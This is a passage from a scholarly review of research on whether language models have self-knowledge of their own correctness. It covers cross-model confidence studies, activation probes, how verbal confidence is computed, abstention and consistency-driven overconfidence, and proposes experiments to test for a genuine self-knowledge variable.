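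### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026) made the comparison between models in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They tested 20 models from seven developers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before attempting a question, each model answered yes or no to a prompt such as whether it could answer correctly without additional information. Moran and Whiting wanted to know whether a model can judge in advance which questions it in particular can answer.

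Moran and Whiting first checked how closely the models' judgments followed a common scale. They assumed that each yes or no comes from a continuous signal, and that a model says yes when its signal passes that model's threshold. From the pattern of answers, they estimated how strongly the models' signals correlated. Counting agreements would not show whether the models shared a scale, because one model may say yes to 90% of questions and another to 50% even if both rank the questions identically. If two models differ only in their thresholds, the less cautious one says yes whenever they disagree.

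The general-knowledge questions came fairly close to this pattern. One factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in the signals, and Moran and Whiting interpret it as an estimate of difficulty that the models share. The evidence for a single scale was weaker for legal questions, where a second factor was nearly as large as the first, and for mathematics and programming, where the statistical method fitted the results poorly.

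The shared estimate was also not very accurate. For general knowledge, it correlated .59 with a similar factor based on which questions the models actually got right. The correlation dropped to .23 when Moran and Whiting left out the questions on which nearly all the models succeeded, failed or made the same prediction. The models could mostly tell very easy questions from very hard ones, but were much worse at sorting the questions in between.

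Even with a shared estimate, each model could still know something extra about itself. Moran and Whiting tested for this with a score they call pairwise calibration, which measures whether model A does better than model B on questions that A says it can answer and B says it can't. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that differences in confidence carry no information about differences in performance. The average was 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for olympiad mathematics and 0.072 for a set of easier competition problems.

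Even these small scores may not reflect self-knowledge. If one model refuses every question and always responds that it can't answer, it will be less confident and less accurate than a competent model that usually responds that it can. The pair will score well even though the first model has not distinguished between any of the questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except the competition problems.

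Numerical ratings can be uninformative too, even though they can show small differences in confidence that yes-or-no answers might hide. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports six models' confidence, from 0 to 100, in a task about identifying a teenager's writing. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between confidence and being right was only .12, and three other models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The models' average confidence ranged from about 62 to 88, so a rating was better evidence of which model gave it than of whether the answer was right. This is one unusual task, but we would expect this result if models differ mainly in their thresholds.

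### Why mathematics looked different

On the competition problems, differences in confidence predicted differences in performance even between equally accurate models. But the effect came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model was trained specifically for step-by-step reasoning. The median score for these pairs was 0.129, while pairs in which both models or neither had this training showed no significant relationship.

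Moran and Whiting found that the reasoning models often worked through the problem before saying whether they could solve it. They used a detector that counted a response as an attempt if it showed at least three of five signs, such as numbered steps, calculation or phrases like "which gives". Such a model's confidence is informative because it has already done much of the task, which gives it evidence that a model answering from the question alone doesn't have.

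This explains why reasoning models had an advantage over the others. It is less clear why two reasoning models showed no relationship. Moran and Whiting say this is expected if both are computing the answer, but if one gets stuck and the other doesn't, their confidence should still differ in the right direction. Perhaps the models rarely got stuck, and said yes whenever they reached an answer, right or wrong.

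Moran and Whiting do not count solving the problem as the kind of self-knowledge they sought. But a student who tries a problem and then says "I can do this" has excellent grounds for a judgment about herself. On Carruthers's view, people often learn about their own minds from what they do. So although the exception shows that the models did not judge their ability in advance, their eventual judgments could still have been about themselves rather than the problem.

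### Reading a model's own activations and another model's

In the 2025 first version of *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026), Xiao, Patil and colleagues had already reported that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from a multiple-choice question alone whether Llama would get it right. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When the two were also given the answer being judged, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it could identify more of the correct answers.

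A record of a model's past successes and failures helped predict its correctness more than being that model did. Xiao and colleagues trained one small model on the records of eight models. On average, it predicted their correctness about two percentage points more accurately than copies of the same small model that were each trained on a single model's record. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a similar result for predictions of behavior. Two small models learned to predict what they would do if a prompt were different, and each learned to predict the other's behavior just as well.

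Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide real self-knowledge. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and five sets of questions, three factual and two mathematical. For each model, they trained a probe to use the model's activations as it read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. They also trained probes to predict whether the first model's answers would be correct from a different model's activations as it read the same question.

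On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not predict its success consistently better than another model's activations did. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that perfectly predicted one model's success on the factual questions would therefore be right about a second model's success about 80% of the time, even with no other information about the second model. This leaves little room for information specific to the second model, drawn from its own activations, to improve the prediction.

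Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Now each model's own probe did better on all three factual sets, closing roughly 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In mathematics there was still no advantage. One likely reason is that each model memorizes somewhat different facts, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on its structure. The factual advantage was near zero in the models' early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving the fact.

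The advantage is real but small. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model to the comparison, the biggest gain, averaged over layers, was 0.034 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The gain reached 0.08 at the best single layer, but even a model's own probe was often barely better than guessing on these disputed questions.

The test also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. The imaginary probe that was right 80 times would be wrong on all 20 disputed questions, because it would predict the source model's success, and on those questions the target model did the opposite. Part of the 5% advantage may therefore come from outside probes predicting the wrong model's success. They could do this only if activations carry information about the particular model that produced them, so the advantage is still evidence of such information. But the 5% is a poor estimate of how much a model's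 own activations add.

### Information present and information used

A probe of a model's activations can find information about the model's own success even when the model's confidence shows almost none. Researchers train the probe on many questions with known results, and it may pick up a pattern that has no effect on what the model says. The probe therefore shows only that the information is present in the activations, while a stated judgment shows what information the model uses when someone asks.

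*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports further signs of this gap in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When simply asked for a percentage, these models give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Their ratings barely separate right answers from wrong ones, while probes on the same questions score between 0.6 and 0.8.

Moran and Whiting found that the models' explanations contained information about their success that their own judgments did not reflect. Each model gave a brief explanation with its yes or no, and Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and the explanation, such as how often words like "maybe" and "wait" appeared. On the legal questions, the classifier predicted Gemini Flash's success with a score of 0.79. Gemini's own judgments, averaged over 20 attempts, scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.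 The classifier beat the model on three of the six benchmarks, but it had the advantage of learning from graded examples. A person with the same records might also find words that predict success but that the speaker never noticed.

Models' stated confidence does seem to reflect some knowledge of particular facts. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares how confidence varies with the fame of a question's subject and with whether the model already knew the specific fact. The models were generally surer about famous subjects. Among obscure subjects, fame made no difference, but the models were slightly surer of facts they had previously got right. Whether they had done so explained about 2% of the variation in confidence. The paper describes this as genuine but weak introspective access. However, some facts about obscure subjects are easier than others for every model,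 so the effect could partly reflect question difficulty.

Training may help models use more of the information they already have. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small Qwen models to choose between solving a problem and handing it to a stronger system. They rewarded choices that matched what the model could solve before this training. Models trained on mathematics or science then chose whether to solve or hand off each of 722 programming problems, and the researchers compared these choices with the models' own success rates and with those of an unrelated model, OLMoE.

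A model's choices correlated with its own success at .22 to .32 when OLMoE's success rate was held constant, but with OLMoE's success at only .04 to .09 when the model's own success rate was held constant. This is the best evidence here that a model's explicit choices can follow its own ability and not just general difficulty. But one small model is a rough measure of general difficulty, because a problem that OLMoE fails may be easy for most other models. Yang and colleagues also did not train a different model on the same record of successes, and Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that such a model might have predicted the Qwen models' success just as well.

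### From shared difficulty to "first-order"

Even if the models' confidence follows a shared scale of difficulty, it could be about the models and not just the questions. People often judge their own abilities from beliefs about what is hard for everyone. Someone who glances at a 30-digit number and thinks "I'll never remember that" is thinking about her own memory, although she would say the same of anyone's.

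A language model could reason in the same way. If its training text describes language models as bad at counting letters, it might conclude that it will probably miscount the letters in a word. Other models trained on similar text would reach the same conclusion about themselves. The models' judgments would correlate almost perfectly, but each would still be about the model that made it. Moran and Whiting conclude that models know what language models as a class can do, which is compatible with this reasoning. Models might also treat "can you answer this?" as "is this easy?", in which case their judgments are first-order. The correlations between models' judgments don't distinguish these two possibilities.

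A judgment that tracks shared difficulty may not rest on public cues. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) reworded mathematical problems in seven ways and measured how often a model's answers agreed. The less consistent a model was, the more other models tended to fail the problem, even among problems the model got right (an average correlation of .49). For example, Qwen3 8B solved a problem about complex numbers but gave the right answer to only two of the seven rewordings, and three-quarters of the models tested got the original wrong. If a model based its confidence on its own inconsistency, it would be using evidence about itself, but its confidence would still track how difficult the problem was for other models.

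A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models give higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to one presented as the user's, largely regardless of whether it is right. Some wrong answers received near-zero confidence when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's. The question is equally hard in both cases, so these ratings don't reflect difficulty alone. The models may represent some answers as their own, or they may only have learned to continue a conversation without contradicting what they said earlier.

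We therefore need to ask separately what a judgment is about and whether the model has privileged access, as Song and colleagues require for introspection. The main findings bear on these questions as follows:

| Study | Is the judgment about the model itself? | Does the model have privileged access? |
|---|---|---|
| Nazzal | Unclear, since a judge of difficulty could be nearly as accurate | Not tested, since no outsider made predictions |
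| Moran and Whiting | Unclear, since a model could judge itself by what is hard for all models | Little sign of it in yes-or-no answers, unless the model solves the problem first |
| Xiao and colleagues | Unclear, since an outsider's equal accuracy doesn't show what either prediction is about | Little sign of it, though agreement between models could hide a small advantage |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Not tested, since the probe makes the prediction and not the model | Private information about facts is present, but perhaps not used; none found in mathematics |
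| Yang and colleagues | Unclear, since "I would fail" and "this would fail" lead to the same choice | Possible, but no outsider learned from the same record |

Ashuach and colleagues' probe may be detecting only how strongly the model retrieves "Canberra" when it reads a question about Australia's capital. Their result may therefore not favor a higher-order reading, even though the information concerns one model's success in particular. As Carruthers and Williams argued about monkeys, responding to a memory doesn't require representing it as a memory.

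A model may not be monitoring itself even when it reports something no outsider could guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses models that researchers trained to make choices according to randomly assigned preferences. The models could later report those preferences, while models without this training could not guess them. But the training might have stored the preferences as facts about the model, which it could recall like any other fact. In that case, its reports would be about itself but would not come from observing how it makes choices.

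## How language models compute the confidence they state

When a language model says it is 70% sure of an answer, it may have worked out the figure when the user asked, or it may have evaluated the answer earlier, stored the result and looked it up. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, intervened on a model's activations to find out which it does. Their results also narrow down what the figure could be about.

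### On request, or stored with the answer

The main experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. The researchers showed the model a question with the answer it had given earlier and asked it to rate its confidence, without any reasoning, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

A model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or marks such as colons. The activations at each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The two tokens that matter most here are the newline right after the answer and the colon at the end of the prompt. At the newline, the model has processed the question and answer but not the request for a rating. It produces its rating at the colon.

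On the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence at the final colon by looking back at the question and answer. On the cached-retrieval hypothesis, it evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result at the newline and retrieves it when asked. Only cached retrieval predicts that changing the activations at the newline will change the rating, and that it will do so in earlier layers than at the colon. Four kinds of intervention supported it:

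| Intervention | Effect at the newline | Effect at the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: add or subtract a pattern for high confidence | Ratings rose or fell, most in layers 21–25 | Ratings rose or fell, most in layers 30–35 |
| Patching: corrupt the answer, then restore the original activations at one token | About 24% of the lost confidence returned at layer 25 | Nearly all of it returned in late layers |
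| Ablation: replace the activations with an average | Ratings were partly disrupted, most at layer 25 | Ratings were partly disrupted after layer 30 |
| Swapping: insert activations from another question | Ratings moved toward those for the other question, most at layer 26 | The same happened in later layers |

None of these interventions had a comparable effect at the token just after the newline. The steering pattern was the difference between the average activations for 25 high-confidence answers and 25 low-confidence ones. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The swaps are especially informative because the question and answer stayed the same. If the newline stored only the answer's content, activations from another question should have disrupted the rating without consistently raising or lowering it.

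The researchers then blocked the flow of information between tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking the flow from the question and answer to the final colon changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from the newline to the colon changed about 21%, with the peak in layers 30–36. Blocking it from the answer to the newline changed about 20%, with the peak in layers 22–28. So the information seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

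With the longer prompt, cutting the direct link from the newline to the colon had no effect, perhaps because the information also travels through the hundred or more tokens in between. But preventing all later tokens from using information from the newline changed 20% of ratings.

Kumaran and colleagues consider cached retrieval the main route but not the only one. Interventions at the newline have modest effects, though changing one token in one layer would miss anything the model stores elsewhere. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, restoring or swapping activations at the newline affected confidence, but ablating them did not. Information about confidence was spread through the written reasoning, so the model could probably still get it from there after the ablation.

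### More than the probability of the words

The simplest first-order account is that stated confidence reflects the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Six measures of those probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Activations at the newline explained another 38 percentage points at the best layer.

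The researchers also tried steering, patching and ablation at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word. None of these interventions affected stated confidence. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question in a computation separate from choosing it, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order model, where a separate signal evaluates each choice.

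If so, the model should be able to detect some of its own errors. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma its answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. When it answered the questions again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The second answers were usually longer and often included reasoning, which may account for some of the gain.

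A first-order system could judge that its own answer was probably wrong when a question has many possible answers. The most probable answer to a trivia question, for example, may have only a 20% chance of being right. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a first-order system could never conclude that it was wrong, because it always chooses the answer it finds most probable. Their argument holds for a choice between two options, like the direction of the moving dots, but not for a trivia question of this kind.

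Better evidence comes from which errors the model caught. The probabilities of the words scored 0.48 at predicting which wrong answers the model would reject, no better than guessing (0.5). Its stated confidence scored 0.74, and a probe of the newline scored 0.96. So the model did not reject answers just because it had preferred them only weakly.

The newline also contained some information about which errors the model could fix. The model changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe predicted which new answers were right slightly better than chance (0.61), while the model's stated confidence did not predict this (0.52).

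### The model's own state, or only the answer?

The evaluation stored at the newline could be like a teacher's marks on an exam. The teacher uses her own knowledge to judge how well answers fit questions, and a teacher who knew less would give different marks, but the marks are about the students' answers. Similarly, the model's evaluation may draw on everything it knows about Australia and still represent only that "Sydney" is probably the wrong answer.

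One experiment in the error-detection study makes this reading more plausible. The researchers replaced some of Gemma's answers with wrong ones written by another model, and changed the label from "Your answer" to "The candidate's answer". Gemma rejected these answers more reliably than its own errors. The newline again predicted whether Gemma's correction would succeed, with scores of 0.81 to 0.86, so the evaluation doesn't depend on Gemma having given the answer. The higher scores don't show that the label matters, because the substituted answers were not the mistakes Gemma tends to make.

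The way these models work supports the same conclusion. The activations at the newline depend only on the text up to that point, so the researchers could paste in an old answer and get the same activations as if the model had just written it. A user typing the same words in the same place would also have produced the same activations. A person may remember hesitating before she said "Sydney", but the model can distinguish its own answer from someone else's only by what the text shows, such as the label "your answer". The label can affect its ratings, since models tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own.

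Fleming argues that confidence in one's own decision is metacognitive because its correctness depends on what one has accepted. This argument would apply if the model were evaluating its acceptance of "Sydney". But the same part of the process also evaluates answers the model never accepted, so an evaluation of the words is enough to explain the results.

The information about which errors the model can fix is a better candidate for a representation of its own knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues say it encodes whether the model knows enough to produce a better answer. It could also reflect that the right answer is easy to find once the first guess is ruled out, which might be true for any model. The researchers controlled for how often Gemma got each question right in 20 tries, but they did not check whether the probe also predicted another model's corrections.

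They also found that the pattern for rejecting an answer was almost unrelated to the pattern for how reliably Gemma knew the answer. They conclude that the error signal is not just a measure of difficulty. But the finding also makes it less likely that the signal means "I know this". Neither inference is secure, because two probes can rely on different activations and still make similar predictions.

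### Confidence and the decision to abstain

So far, the model's confidence has affected only what it says about its answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether it also affects whether a model answers at all. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each, in four phases:

1. The models answered every question, and the researchers measured their confidence from the probabilities of the options. In a separate step, the models also stated their confidence.
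2. The models got a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's activations while it decided.
4. The researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold.

In the first phase, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain. This effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the question's topic and wording, or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

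Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, on 66.5% when the researchers steered its confidence down as far as they tried, and on 7.0% when they steered it up. In a statistical analysis, a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the real answers accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how much confidence the model needed before answering accounted for 26%.

These results are less direct evidence about confidence than they seem. The researchers found the steering pattern by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions on which the preference was slight. The pattern may therefore partly represent a tendency to answer instead of abstaining, and adding that tendency would change how often Gemma abstains whether or not it was estimating its chances of being right. The statistical analysis has a similar problem,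 because the probability of the abstain option almost determines whether Gemma abstains.

The fourth phase avoids this problem, since the researchers changed only the instructions. GPT-4o abstained more at higher thresholds, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it would skip. But it did not follow the instructions exactly. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even at a threshold of about 46%.

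Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for the options' probabilities. Yet it was a worse guide to whether the answer was right. Koriat likewise describes people who followed their confidence when choosing which answers to submit, even when it was a poor guide. Kumaran and colleagues say the pattern fits a second-order model but doesn't establish one.

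### Confidence that does not govern effort

Models don't always use their confidence to control what they do. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their chances of being right before and after attempting 100 problems. They call these ratings "feeling of knowing" and "judgment of learning", although the second is confidence in an answer, not a prediction about later memory. Higher ratings generally went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when they were less confident. Anthropic's models often wrote shorter reasoning when they were confident, while several open models wrote more.

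A model that writes more when it is confident may still be controlling its effort sensibly. People also search their memories for longer when they have a stronger feeling of knowing, and it makes sense to give up early on a hopeless problem. The finding is better evidence that the models don't all follow the same policy than that they ignore their confidence.

Cao and colleagues then trained a small external classifier to decide from Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings whether the model should retry a problem. A separate step chose among its attempts. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9% across 1,859 problems. It rose from 16% to 42% where the model's first rating was low, but fell from 67% to 64% where it was high. Some of the gain probably came from the extra attempts. In a test on 100 problems, the system got 47.0% right, while retrying at random with the same average number of attempts got 45.7%.

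So the same kind of signal can control a decision in one setting and not in another. In the abstention study, the prompt offered the model a choice that depended on how sure it was. Nobody told the nine models to adjust how long they reasoned, and the researchers built the system that did use their ratings.

In the abstention study, an evaluation guides whether to continue trying to answer, which Proust requires for metacognition. But she also requires conscious feelings, and none of these experiments tests for them. If Cao and colleagues' classifier controls this decision, Proust could say that the metacognition belongs at most to the whole system, not to the model alone.

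Carruthers holds that using a signal to control behavior doesn't change what the signal is about. The abstention prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, and an instruction to abstain if none seemed clearly correct, to avoid an error. A model could follow this instruction by estimating that every option was likely to be wrong, much as a monkey might skip a trial because it expects a time-out. Carruthers and Williams accept that a signal meaning "unknown" can represent one's own ignorance without a model of one's mind. But abstaining doesn't show that a language model has such a signal, because judging that none of the options looks right would lead to the same choice.

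### Confidence in consistent mistakes

Training might give a model a better estimate of its own knowledge. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They measured accuracy as the probability a model gave to the right option. On new topics, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from .04 before training to .73 after.

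The .04 is for confidence that the models stated as a number, while the .73 is for a probe that the researchers trained together with changes to the model. After this training, the model could no longer answer questions. So the improvement shows that a model can learn to carry useful information about its accuracy, but not that it learned to state its confidence well.

The researchers then asked what the probe was tracking. They compared accuracy with consistency, which measures how strongly the model favors one option, whether or not it is correct:

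consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when the model favors no option. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a 97% probability of being Australia's capital, and gives 1% each to "Canberra" and two other cities. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A model that gave "Canberra" 97% would have the same consistency but an accuracy of 0.97.

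On questions close to the training data, the models' trained confidence followed accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on arithmetic, its confidence correlated .99 with accuracy and .84 with consistency. On less familiar topics, confidence followed consistency more closely. When the same model was trained on medical questions and tested on other medical specialties, its confidence correlated .81 with accuracy and .94 with consistency. It was therefore far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when they were tested on science or medicine.

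Koriat's self-consistency model predicts the same kind of mistake in people. A firmly held false belief may be impossible to tell from a true one by introspection. Koriat's measure is the agreement among the considerations a person brings to mind, while Yax and colleagues measure how a language model divides its probability among the answers. The language models were also trained extensively on their actual accuracy, but still relied on consistency when the topic was new.

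Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency "first-person" metacognition because the model uses a property of its own internal state. They liken tracking accuracy to a "third-person" view, in which the model learns how well it does on certain topics, as an outsider could. The consistency signal seems to come from inside the model. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy, so it wasn't simply reading the output probabilities.

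But as with private cues in people and monkeys, a signal's source doesn't establish what it is about. A probe that tracks a model's consistency may reflect only that one option looks much better than the rest. Different models may also be consistent on the same questions, and the researchers didn't test whether one model's probe predicted another's consistency. A probe that is accurate only on questions similar to the training data looks more like the earlier contestant's table of past results than a general estimate of what the model knows.

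### An experiment on the model's own knowledge

To show that a model has a variable for its own knowledge, researchers would have to separate that variable from the quality of the answer and the ease of the question. They could start by manipulating a cue, such as by mentioning Sydney many times before asking for Australia's capital. Suppose this makes the model more likely to answer "Sydney" and more confident in that answer. In half the trials, they could also warn the model that the city names were inserted at random. If the signal at the newline is lower in the trials with the warning, the model has discounted the cue. The warning would have to come before the answer, since the signal at the newline can't depend on later text.

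Discounting wouldn't be enough, because a model could also revise an estimate of how easy the question is. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a set of obscure facts and leave another copy untrained. They would then tell the trained copy what each had learned and ask it to predict its own success and the other copy's. If a variable in the trained copy represents its own knowledge, steering that variable should change its prediction about itself and its decision to look something up, but have much less effect on its prediction about the other copy. Cutting the answer options from four to two should raise the trained copy's chance of being right without changing that variable.

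None of these studies tested whether a model discounts a cue after learning that it is misleading. The abstention study changed the threshold for acting on confidence but not the evidence behind it. Yax and colleagues changed the topic and found that the trained signal partly transfers, but the task was always to predict accuracy.

There is more evidence for reuse across tasks. The error-detection study found that the newline carries information relevant to rating an answer, checking it and revising it. A probe for errors in trivia answers also worked on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, though the patterns that indicated which errors the model could fix did not transfer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that largely the same internal components inflate stated confidence across datasets. But a general evaluation of answers would be just as useful in all these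 tasks as an estimate of the model's own knowledge, and none of the studies compared a model's estimate of its own knowledge with its estimate of another model's.
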